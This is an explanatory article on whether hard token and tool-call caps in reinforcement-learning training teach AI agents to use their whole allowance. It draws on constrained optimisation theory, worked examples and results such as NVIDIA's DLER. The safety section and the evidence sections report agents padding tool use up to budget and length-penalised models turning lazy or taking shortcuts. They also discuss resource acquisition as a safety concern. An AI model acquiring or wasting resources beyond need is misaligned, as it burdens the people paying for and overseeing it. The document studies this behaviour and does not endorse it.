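# Do hard resource caps teach AI agents to use everything they are allowed?

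## The question and the ideas it needs

Developers of AI models often limit how much text a model may write, how many calls it may make to tools such as a search engine, or how many steps it may take on a task. Many apply such limits during training too, where they can shape the model's habits as well as save money, because training reinforces behavior that earns reward. A model trained under a fixed allowance might learn to stop when the work is done or to use the whole allowance.

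In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model at the chip company NVIDIA to solve mathematics problems. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. They cut off every response at 4,000 tokens and gave no reward to any that ran past the limit. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. A correct answer of 3,900 tokens therefore received the same reward as a correct answer of 900, although it used more than four times as many tokens.

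The worry is that this indifference becomes a habit of using everything up to the limit. Extra checking doesn't lower the model's reward until it reaches the limit, so the model has no incentive to stop sooner. The alternative is to subtract a little reward for every token. The 900-token answer then earns more reward than the 3,900-token one, and the model can learn to stop when another token would add less reward than the penalty takes away. The hope is that it would keep doing so after the penalty is removed.

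### How a reward changes a model

A language model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given everything the model has read and written so far. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by having the model attempt tasks. A program turns each result into a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics, the scoring can be very simple. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes a symbolic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the intermediate working need not affect the score.

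A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model during training. An agent acts over many turns, calling tools and reading what they return, so its rollout covers the whole chain of turns.

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several rollouts of the same task, 16 in the case of Liu and colleagues, and scores each one against the others:

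$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that this happens whether all the rollouts are correct or all are wrong. A very short limit can therefore stall learning. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes "reward starvation", in which every attempt hits the limit before it reaches an answer, leaving no differences in reward to learn from.

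### Caps and prices in one group

Write $R$ for the task reward (1 or 0), $C$ for the amount of the resource used and $B$ for the limit. A hard cap stops the run at the limit or withholds its reward, while use below the limit costs nothing:

$$R_{\text{cap}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[C \le B]$$

The last factor is 1 if the run stays within the limit and 0 if it does not. Truncation is a hard cap on answer length in training, of the kind Liu and colleagues used. A per-unit price $\lambda$ instead takes something off for each token, call or step, from the first one on:

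$$R_{\text{price}} = R - \lambda C$$

Suppose the model samples four answers to one problem, all correct and all under 4,000 tokens. With an illustrative price of 0.0001 per token, the two rules give:

| Answer length (tokens) | Reward under the cap | Advantage | Reward under the price | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | +1.20 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.69 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.57 |
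| 3,900 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | −1.33 |

Unlike the cap, which scores all four answers equally, the length penalty ranks them by length. (The size of the penalty hardly matters in this group, because dividing by $\sigma_R$ cancels $\lambda$ when every answer is correct. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages.) If two of the four run past the limit, the rewards under the cap become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then pushes the model away from overrunning, but it reinforces the 3,900-token answer just as strongly as the 900-token one.

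Still, a zero advantage leaves answer length where it was. Something else has to drive use up towards the cap, and the obvious candidate is that longer working gets more problems right. The cap also pushes length down, because lengths vary from one rollout to the next. A policy whose answers average 3,900 tokens will exceed a 4,000-token cap fairly often and lose reward each time. Constrained optimisation theory predicts full use of a limit only when the limit is binding, meaning that the best policy would use more without it. Where the task needs less than the allowance, the reward formula alone does not determine what a model will do with the slack.

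### What researchers have argued

Developers who write about limits often complain that models use too little of their budget, which is the opposite of the worry that caps teach them to use all of it. When one of their runs levelled off near 2,000 tokens with 4,000 allowed, Liu and colleagues treated this as a defect and changed the training so that the model would "fully exploit the target token budget". Raschka relays a similar warning from the technical report on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that a fixed token budget can make a model overfit to short solutions and lose its ability to benefit from more thinking. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes only reasoning above a budget. It deliberately gives no reward for further shortening below the budget, to limit the incentive to drop evidence the answer needs.

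Two papers suggest that agents can learn to use computation efficiently when using it lowers their reward. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), agents playing Atari video games could control how often they processed the screen and chose a move, and their reward included a penalty for that computation. They did better on 75% of the games with the same training compute, and their behaviour was on average 33 times more efficient. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) applies a per-token penalty to language models and raises it on problems the model already solves reliably. Average token use fell by half without a significant loss of performance, and the models used a larger share of their tokens on hard problems than they did under fixed budgets.

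*LACONIC* (2026) objects that a length penalty fixed in advance makes training optimize a surrogate for the task reward. If the penalty is too high, the model learns to use fewer tokens even when that makes its answers wrong.

A hard cap can also teach an agent to use fewer tokens without an explicit penalty for each one. Yang and colleagues put three problems into one response under a shared cap of 8,000 tokens, with credit for each correct answer completed before the cut-off. Tokens wasted on the first problem may then leave too few for the third. In their run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average response shrank from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens while the accuracy reward rose, with the cap fixed throughout. The arrangement works because tokens saved on one problem can be used on another. Saving tokens has no such benefit when a single problem fits comfortably under its limit.

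*The Halt Vector* (2026) is sceptical of both camps. In its experiments, length penalties and per-problem budgets removed the longest rambling answers, but the typical rollout did not stop earlier. It attributes this to scoring a trace of about 5,000 tokens with a single number, which gives the model very little information about where in the trace it should have stopped.

### Telling waste from need

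Saturation means spending up to the limit or very near it. It is productive if the last units help with the task and wasteful if they do not. Restraint means stopping when further use would add little, even where more is allowed and nobody enforces a limit. To tell productive from wasteful saturation, an experimenter has to change the cap and see whether the success rate changes, because a chart showing usage clustered at the cap does not distinguish the two.

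*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives a clear example of productive use. An agent answered 258 questions by querying a database under a limit on tool calls. With 10 calls allowed, it used them all on 118 questions, and its accuracy was 63.6%. Raising the limit to 30 cut the number of exhausted runs to 11 and improved accuracy sharply. Higher limits changed little, and use levelled off at an average of about 13 tool-calling turns, even with 50 calls allowed. The agent had reached the 10-call limit so often because it needed more calls.

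Wasteful use gives a different result under the same test. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a search tool that returned only irrelevant text. Models that knew they had eight actions tended to answer on the eighth. When the experimenters doubled the budget, the models tended to answer on the sixteenth and called the search tool roughly twice as often, but did not succeed more often. The experiment did not train the models under a cap, so it illustrates wasteful saturation but does not establish its cause.

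Token use that clusters near a cap proves little by itself. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), dropping the length penalty for the 4-billion-parameter model left about a third of reasoning traces unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, compared with about a tenth under a milder penalty, yet accuracy on paired test questions rose to 61.7%. That accuracy is for the model's behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't show that the last tokens of the unfinished traces were useful, but treating the clustering as pure waste would miss the gain. Measurements taken early in training can also mislead. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model that consistently hit its token limit for the first 2,000 training steps and then settled at around 350 tokens.

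Restraint is harder to test because the experimenter has to remove the enforced limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) measure natural compliance, which is how often a model finishes within a stated budget when nothing cuts it off. They point out that staying within the limit during training with truncation is no evidence that a model has learned to stop, since every rollout ends by the limit whatever the model does. Natural compliance is necessary but not sufficient for restraint under a stated budget, because an agent that uses 30 steps out of 30 on every task, easy or hard, complies perfectly. A restrained agent would use few steps on the easy tasks, and would still do so if the budget rose to 60.

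Low use does not prove restraint either, because a model can also use less by quitting too soon. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a forum study of the small open model Qwen3-4B, found more laziness and more shortcut strategies after training with a length penalty, though nothing its authors considered critically bad. A drop in use counts as restraint only if the success rate stays roughly the same.

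### Why the answer matters for safety

A habit of taking everything permitted would be a mild form of acquisitiveness. Safety researchers have long worried about the strong form, in which a capable system gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post, lists extreme resource acquisition among the bad behaviours that strong optimisation can drive, and suggests that the physical nature of an agent's thinking might help to induce safer behaviour. Another post, *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, goes further and proposes that no general AI should exist with "scope-sensitive" goals, roughly those for which more is always better. Restraint in that sense concerns a system's goals, which is a much larger matter than whether it ends a search on time. Padding a proof to 3,900 tokens does not show that a model wants anything.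 But experiments can already test whether training under limits produces a general tendency to take the maximum, while only tokens and search calls are at stake.

Developers already use limits and per-token penalties to train widely used models. According to Raschka, when Moonshot trained its newer model, Kimi K3, it replaced the reward with −1 whenever a response exceeded its budget, even if the response was correct. Raschka also reports that Thinking Machines penalized its model Inkling for each token, at a rate that depended on the requested effort.

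In deployment, caps are spreading because agents now run for hours with nobody watching. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, Anthropic's guide to its spending caps, that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost." In the guide's demonstration, an agent used up a $0.10 cap, then finished by itself at $1.83 after the cap was raised to $5.00. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* forces a model's reasoning to end at a set number of tokens, and Docker's *Budget* setting stops an agent's run at a ceiling on money, tokens or time. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the programmer and writer Willison (2026) wants such limits switched on by default and notes that Amazon and Google have begun to offer them for cloud services.

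A cap of this kind limits the damage from a runaway agent, whatever the agent has learned. Microsoft's *TokenOps* article calls a budget cap a fail-safe and "by no means an optimization strategy". If agents habitually spend to the limit, the usual bill will be the maximum the cap allows. Some controls don't enforce a limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* feature shows the model a running countdown of tokens, but the countdown is only advisory, so it saves tokens only if the model stops on its own.

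## Why an optimal policy uses up a limit that binds

The best policy uses its whole allowance if a larger allowance would let it earn more reward. Constrained optimisation theory states this condition precisely. Most of the theory comes from safe reinforcement learning, where cost usually measures hazards such as collisions, but the mathematics is the same when cost counts tokens, tool calls or steps.

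### Turning a limit into a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a model of sequential choice in which an agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays under a threshold. Write $R(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ over many runs, $C(\pi)$ for its average cost and $d$ for the threshold. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

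Suppose a model can make either a short or a long attempt at each problem of some kind. A short attempt takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. A long attempt takes 5,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. Without a limit, the best policy always makes the long attempt. An average budget of 3,000 tokens per problem rules that out, so the limit binds. The best remaining policy makes the long attempt on a random half of the problems and the short attempt on the rest. It uses exactly 3,000 tokens on average and succeeds 75% of the time.

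The usual way to solve such problems is to move the limit into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a non-negative number. For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian amounts to training with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit used.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, list conditions that together guarantee that a policy is optimal. The policy must respect the limit, and each of its actions must maximise reward minus priced cost, counting everything that follows from the action. The multiplier must also satisfy complementary slackness:

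$$\lambda\,(C(\pi) - d) = 0$$

Under complementary slackness, the product of the limit's Lagrange multiplier and the unused allowance is zero, so either the optimal policy uses its full allowance or the multiplier is zero. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) derives complementary slackness from Slater's condition, which requires only that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Token budgets normally meet this condition, since a model can always answer briefly.

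At the optimum, the multiplier equals the extra reward that one more unit of allowance would bring, which is called the shadow price of the limit. In the example, a long attempt uses 4,000 more tokens than a short one and raises the success rate by 30 percentage points. One more token of average budget therefore raises the success rate by 0.3/4,000, or 0.000075.

### The proof, and how far it reaches

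If every policy that is best without the limit breaks it, then every policy that is best under the limit has an average cost of exactly $d$. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The proof is by contradiction. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is best under the limit, and suppose that its average cost is less than $d$. Let $\pi^\circ$ be a policy that is best without the limit, so its average cost is more than $d$.

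1. $\pi^\circ$ earns strictly more than $\pi^*$. If the two earned the same, $\pi^*$ would also be best without the limit while respecting it, which contradicts the starting assumption.
2. Toss a biased coin before each run. With a small probability $t$, follow $\pi^\circ$ for the whole run, and otherwise follow $\pi^*$. The average reward is now $(1-t)R(\pi^*) + tR(\pi^\circ)$, which is more than $R(\pi^*)$.
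3. The average cost rises in the same proportion. It stays within the limit as long as

$$t \le \frac{d - C(\pi^*)}{C(\pi^\circ) - C(\pi^*)}$$

The top and bottom of this fraction are both positive, so some suitable $t$ exists.

4. The mixture respects the limit and earns more than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ was not the best policy after all.

A model that always makes the short attempt leaves 2,000 of its 3,000 tokens unused. The long attempt uses 4,000 more tokens than the short one, so the model can make it on up to half of its problems. Doing so on half of them raises its success rate from 60% to 75%.

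Fan and colleagues prove the result without the coin, which makes the proof easier to picture. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a record of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The average of two such records is the record of a third policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the first two policies' rewards and costs. The result therefore holds even for policies that choose each action based only on the current state, with no memory of an earlier coin toss.

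The theorem is about average cost, so it doesn't imply that any particular run ends at the limit. In the example, no attempt uses 3,000 tokens. The theorem also describes the best policy, which training may not find. Fan and colleagues extend it to neural networks only where the network can match the exact constrained optimum. They add that a policy below the limit can't always gain reward through a small change. Using slightly more of the limit helps only where the changes that raise cost also tend to raise reward.

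### When the limit is loose

If a policy that is best without the limit already stays within it, the limit doesn't bind, its shadow price is zero, and the policy remains optimal. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves this for a system that tracks remote sources under a resource limit.

If a model always solves a problem in 900 tokens, padding the answer to 3,900 under a limit of 4,000 is just as optimal as stopping, since both policies satisfy every optimality condition with $\lambda = 0$. The theory doesn't predict that the model will use tokens it doesn't need, but it also gives no reason for the model to avoid doing so.

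Training methods built on the Lagrangian inherit this indifference. Their designers rarely know the right multiplier in advance, so the method adjusts it during training, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the fall as useful because it lets training focus on the main reward and any other limits. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a fixed policy and shows that the penalty stays at zero until average cost passes the limit. So when a limit is loose, training soon stops pushing the agent to use less.

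A training method can also reward an agent for using more resources. Fan and colleagues use their theorem to design an algorithm whose update raises cost whenever average cost is below the limit. The multiplier implied by the update can turn negative, which amounts to rewarding the agent for each unit of cost. Raising cost this way recovers lost reward when the limit binds. But the proof that cost converges to the limit doesn't require the limit to bind, so under a loose token budget the same update would teach the agent to use up the whole budget, including tokens it doesn't need.

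### When a price can stand in for a limit

A developer who knew the shadow price could drop the limit and instead subtract that price from the agent's reward for each unit used. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that is optimal under the limit is also optimal under the right price, but that price may make other policies optimal too.

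This happens with the short and long attempts. At a penalty of 0.000075 per token, the short attempt earns 0.6 − 0.075 and the long one earns 0.9 − 0.375. Both come to 0.525, so every mixture of the two scores the same. At a slightly higher penalty, the best policy always makes the short attempt and uses 1,000 tokens. At a slightly lower one, it always makes the long attempt and uses 5,000. No penalty alone determines the half-and-half mixture that the budget requires.

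Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a starker example. An agent moves between a central place and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible in the centre. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem exactly. If the two requirements are replaced with rewards for time in each region, and both rewards are lower than the reward for the centre, the agent returns to the centre as often as it can. If one region has a higher reward than anywhere else, the agent stays there forever. The correct policy is optimal only when all three rewards are equal, in which case every policy is optimal.

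For CMDPs in general, the search for an optimal policy has to include policies that randomise. Without constraints, it is enough to search among policies that always take the same action in the same state. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* credits this point to Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

Optimal policies don't need to randomise much. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proved that, for a broad class of problems with $K$ limits on average cost, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) sharpens a related bound by counting only the limits that bind. If $r$ independent limits bind, a mixture of $r + 1$ deterministic policies is enough. An agent with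 a single average token budget therefore needs to mix at most two deterministic policies, such as "always short" and "always long".

Language models sample their tokens at random, so they can represent such a mixture. Training may still have trouble settling on it, because near the point where the two extreme policies tie, a small change in the multiplier flips the best policy from one to the other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this happen when their agent switched between always staying in a region and always leaving it. They solve it by continuing to update the multiplier after training, while the agent is operating, so that the alternation averages out to the required behaviour. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen short so far, and the agent keeps to its limits only while the updates continue.

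### Averages, single runs and the chance of overspending

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average, so a model can use less of it on one task and more on another, and the right amount for one task depends on what happens in the others. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which a process has an even chance of entering a branch where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. The overall limit is 12.5%, which leaves only 5% for the other branch. There the agent must turn down an option that pays $20 a step but involves bad states 10% of the time, and accept one that pays $10. If it had started in that branch, the full 12.5% would have applied and it could have taken the $20.

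Rare events can produce the opposite distortion. In another of their examples, a person must keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because such an unlikely event barely affects the average. Similarly, an average token budget can allow an agent to use an enormous number of tokens on a rare type of task.

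An acceptable average cost can therefore include runs with very high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) compares methods that limit average cost with one that shows the agent its remaining budget and aims to keep every run within the limit. On a task with a simulated car, one of the average-cost methods had a mean cost of 16.65, and a tenth of its runs had a cost of 51 or more. The per-run method had a mean cost of 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had a cost of zero. The two methods performed almost equally well on the task itself.

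The boundary proof doesn't carry over to hard caps, including truncation, because they apply to every run, and the mixture in step 2 would break the cap whenever the coin selected the policy that uses more. In the example of the short and long attempts, a cap of 4,000 tokens per problem binds, since the best policy would use 5,000 without it. But the long attempt no longer fits under the cap, and if nothing between the two is of any use, the best policy uses 1,000 tokens and leaves 3,000 unused. A binding cap on each run leads to full use only if the model can turn small amounts of extra use into extra reward.

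A developer can also limit the probability of overspending, for example by allowing at most 5% of runs to pass 4,000 tokens. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated Mars rover under this kind of limit. The rover had to find a short path to its goal while keeping its chance of hitting a rock below a threshold, and shorter paths had more rocks. With a lower threshold, the rover learned a safer route. The share of runs that overspend is an average, so the boundary proof applies to it. If overspending increases reward and the limit binds, the best policy overspends on exactly 5% of runs. Once a run has passed 4,000 tokens, the limit does not discourage it from using more.

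### A worked example with easy and hard tasks

Suppose now that success rises smoothly with the number of tokens $n$:

$$p(n) = 1 - e^{-n/k}$$

The constant $k$ is 300 for easy tasks and 3,000 for hard ones. Every additional $k$ tokens cut the remaining chance of failure by a factor of about 2.7. The value of one more token is the slope of this curve, $e^{-n/k}/k$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Under a price of $\lambda$ per token, the best policy stops where the slope has fallen to $\lambda$:

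$$n = k \ln \frac{1}{k\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the optimal policy uses about 1,260 tokens on an easy task and 5,690 on a hard one. With a cap of 4,000 tokens per task instead, a strict maximiser uses all 4,000 on both, because success never quite reaches 100% and another token always helps a little. The table assumes equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

| Rule | Tokens, easy | Success, easy | Tokens, hard | Success, hard | Average tokens | Average success |
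|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.00005 per token | 1,260 | 98.5% | 5,690 | 85.0% | 3,476 | 91.8% |
| Cap of 4,000 on each task | 4,000 | >99.99% | 4,000 | 73.6% | 4,000 | 86.8% |
| Average budget of 3,476 | 1,260 | 98.5% | 5,690 | 85.0% | 3,476 | 91.8% |

An optimal policy uses more tokens under the cap than under the price but solves fewer tasks, because the cap leads it to use too many tokens on easy tasks and too few on hard ones. At 4,000 tokens, the shadow price of the cap is about 0.000000005 on an easy task and 0.00009 on a hard one, some 16,000 times higher. Moving 1,000 tokens from an easy task to a hard one would raise success on the hard task by about 7.5 percentage points and lower it on the easy task by less than 0.005 points.

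The cap strictly binds on both tasks, so the size of the shadow price is more informative than whether the limit binds. Using 4,000 tokens instead of 3,000 on an easy task prevents about one failure in 23,000 attempts, a difference that would almost never show up in training that compares 16 rollouts at a time. If a trained model did fill the cap on easy tasks, a habit of long working carried over from the hard tasks would be a more plausible explanation than the reward for those last tokens.

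An average budget of 3,476 tokens reproduces the price's allocation exactly, because its shadow price is 0.00005. The match depends on the mix of tasks. If nine tasks in ten were easy, the price would still lead to 1,260 tokens on each easy task and 5,690 on each hard one, and average use would fall to about 1,700. The best policy under the budget would still use an average of 3,476 tokens, with about 2,190 on each easy task and 15,000 on each hard one, and the shadow price would drop to about 0.000002. The results differ because a price fixes the value that the last token must have, while a budget fixes the total. This contrast is central to the economist Martin Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities.

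### Where trained agents end up

Robot and game benchmarks test the boundary theorem more directly than they test hard caps on tokens, because their limits mostly apply to averages and their costs are things like motor strain and collisions. *LACONIC* similarly limits the average length of a language model's answers.

Early results were mixed. In 2018, Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque, using a penalty multiplier that adjusted during training. Five robots ended between 24% and 26.7%. The sixth, a four-legged robot called Ant, used only 15.2%, although it had used 36.7% without a torque penalty. Fixed penalties gave much less predictable results. With a penalty of 0.1, torque ranged from 13.6% to 32.8% depending on the robot.

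Ending near the limit didn't mean training had found the best policy. One of the five, a two-legged walker, had used only 24.6% torque without a penalty and earned a reward of 3,364. The limit hardly affected that policy, so in theory the multiplier should have fallen to zero, leaving the policy unchanged. The walker trained with the multiplier used 25.2% and earned just 592.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the standard multiplier made costs overshoot the limit or swing around it in most of the environments of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots. The multiplier responds late because it accumulates past violations. To fix this, they used a method from control engineering that treats the limit as a setpoint, like the target temperature of a thermostat. Their controller also reacts to the current violation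 and to the trend in costs, which damped the swings.

More recent evidence comes from Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, a benchmark of six tasks built on the video game Doom. Depending on the task, an agent incurs cost by standing on lava, picking up poison, harming bystanders or carrying too much. They trained each method for 500 million steps and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. These are the final costs for five of the tasks at the easiest level:

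| Task | Cost ignored | Cost subtracted from reward at a fixed rate | Standard multiplier | Stooke and colleagues' controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 109.30 | 3.67 | 52.41 | 49.79 |
| Volcanic Venture | 172.93 | 5.44 | 52.00 | 50.53 |
| Remedy Rush | 52.44 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | 41.06 | 24.04 | 5.61 | 5.03 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 14.28 | 8.45 | 5.62 | 5.25 |

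Both adaptive methods ended with costs near 50 on two tasks and near 5 on the other three, regardless of how much cost an unrestricted agent incurred. Tomilin and colleagues report that the standard multiplier keeps cost close to the threshold but with fluctuations, while the controller meets the threshold consistently. When they raised or lowered the thresholds, the agents' costs rose or fell too, and tighter limits led to lower rewards. This is productive saturation, because the extra cost allowed by looser limits came with higher reward.

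The fixed rate produced no such pattern. On harder levels, it sometimes led agents to give up. In Remedy Rush, where agents collect health items among poisonous ones, both their costs and their rewards fell to almost nothing at the second and third levels. A rate that suits one task can be far too high for another, so this result is stronger evidence about the chosen rate than about fixed rates in general.

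Some methods don't reach a limit that binds. Fan and colleagues tested two methods that correct the policy without a learned multiplier, using a single navigation task. Both settled well inside the limit and earned less reward than the algorithm designed to reach it.

HASARD also contains a case where agents left much of their allowance unused. At the hardest level of Armament Burden, the two adaptive methods ended at costs of about 32 and 34, compared with about 50 at the easier levels. Agents in this task carry weapons back to a base, and overloading raises cost but also slows them down. The agents that ignored cost reached a cost of 118 and earned a reward of 1.99, while those trained with the controller earned 2.78. Higher cost brought no extra reward there, so the agents apparently had nothing to gain by using the rest of their allowance.

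## How cutting off long answers shapes reasoning length

A model trained with truncation can't control the exact length of its answers, because two attempts at the same problem can differ by thousands of tokens. To lower its risk of running past the cap, it has to make its answers shorter in general.

### What truncation rewards, step by step

Suppose a model would always solve a problem if its answers were never cut off. Its answer lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 800 tokens, and the cap is 4,000 tokens.

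1. Every answer that ends within 4,000 tokens earns 1 and every longer one earns 0, so the average reward is the share of answers that finish in time.
2. If the average length is $\mu$, that share is $\Phi\big(\tfrac{4000-\mu}{800}\big)$, where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a point.
3. Lowering the average by one token moves a thin slice of answers from just above the cap to just below it. The gain in reward is the height of the bell curve at the cap:

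$$\frac{1}{800}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{4000-\mu}{800}\right)$$

4. As the average falls, the cap ends up far out in the tail of the curve, where few answers lie, and the gain shrinks.

| Average length | Answers over the cap | Reward gained per 100 tokens of shortening | Groups of 16 with at least one overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 31% | 0.044 | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 0.023 | 83% |
| 2,400 | 2.3% | 0.0067 | 31% |
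| 2,000 | 0.6% | 0.0022 | 9.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 0.0006 | 2% |

The pressure to shorten answers persists when their average length is well below the cap, but it weakens quickly. It is about 20 times weaker at an average of 2,000 tokens than at 3,600. At 2,000, only about one in ten groups of 16 rollouts contains an answer that exceeds the cap. In the other groups, every answer earns a reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from them.

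Standard GRPO makes this fade less steep because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives rare failures more weight. In a group of 16 answers, a single overrun gets an advantage of −3.9 if the other 15 are correct. With that division, the pull is about 11 times weaker at 2,000 tokens than at 3,600, rather than 20 times weaker.

Exceeding the length limit reduces the reward only if the answer would have been correct. A wrong answer gets 0 reward at any length, so plain truncation does not directly discourage long attempts that fail.

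Truncation favors shorter answers, but on hard tasks longer working also raises the chance of success. For the hard task in the worked example with easy and hard tasks, the chance of success after $n$ tokens is $1 - e^{-n/3000}$. A model whose answers were always the same length would use all 4,000 tokens. With a standard deviation of 800 tokens, the best average length is about 2,850. About 7% of answers still overrun, and a longer average would lose more to overruns than it gained in correct answers. If the standard deviation halves to 400, the best average rises to about 3,225. So on hard tasks, truncation should lead models to keep their average length below the cap, with a wider margin for models whose lengths vary more.

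If answers to an easy task average 900 tokens with a standard deviation of 300, the cap is ten standard deviations above the average, and truncation puts no pressure on the model to shorten or lengthen its answers. In practice, answer lengths often have a long tail of rambling answers, so some pressure can remain even when the typical answer is short.

### NVIDIA's 4,000-token cap

Earlier attempts to shorten reasoning by cutting off long answers had often reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues argued in October 2025 that the training method was at fault, not the cap. They trained two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems in batches of 512. Their method, DLER, keeps the simple cap and changes three other parts of the training.

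A tight cap makes the learning signal noisier. Before any training, the variance of the advantages was 0.4 with a 4,000-token cap and 0.29 with a 16,000-token cap. DLER therefore changes how GRPO scales rewards. It still subtracts each group's average reward, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. Accuracy on AIME-24, the 2024 exams of a hard American mathematics competition, kept falling under standard GRPO but began to recover after about 100 steps with the new scaling.

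DLER also loosens a restriction on updates. GRPO limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability, and it ignores the learning signal from tokens that pass the limit. Only about 1% of tokens passed it, but many of them were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. Blocking those updates narrows the range of approaches the model tries, so DLER raises the upper limit to let more of these words become more likely.

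The last change, dynamic sampling, discards every problem whose 16 attempts all score 0 or all score 1. The program keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full.

After 450 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter answers and was slightly more accurate on all five test sets:

| Test set | Length before (tokens) | Length after (tokens) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
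|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3,999 | 1,634 | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Minerva | 5,199 | 2,058 | 49.8% | 53.9% |
| AMC | 7,461 | 2,512 | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| Olympiad | 8,837 | 2,592 | 58.2% | 60.5% |
| AIME-24 | 13,241 | 3,230 | 55.4% | 55.6% |

The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens, so the training cap did not cut these answers short. The AIME-24 average was 770 tokens below that cap, which fits the prediction that models leave a safety margin on hard tasks. Even on AIME-24, answers became three quarters shorter with no loss of accuracy, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

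The MATH average is harder to explain by direct pressure alone. It fell from almost exactly 4,000 tokens, where a cap pulls hardest, to about 1,600. In the bell-curve example, the pull at 1,600 tokens is about 80 times weaker than at 3,600. A likely explanation is that the same habits lengthen both easy and hard answers. In AIME-24 answers, the average number of words and phrases such as "Wait", "But" and "Going back" fell from 207 to 51. A model that learns to recheck less on hard problems will probably recheck less on easy ones too.

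A looser cap gave a similar result on easy problems. When Liu and colleagues trained a different model, with 8 billion parameters, under a cap of 6,000 tokens, its answers averaged 1,843 tokens on MATH and 3,867 on AIME-24. The cap was 50% higher, but answers on MATH, the easier test, were only about 200 tokens longer than under the tighter cap. The comparison is rough because the starting model and one training setting also differed.

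### Two training curves under one cap

Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling to fix the run in which response length had levelled off near 2,000 tokens. The average response length in the training batch then fell quickly and rose gradually, which they describe as the model learning to use its budget.

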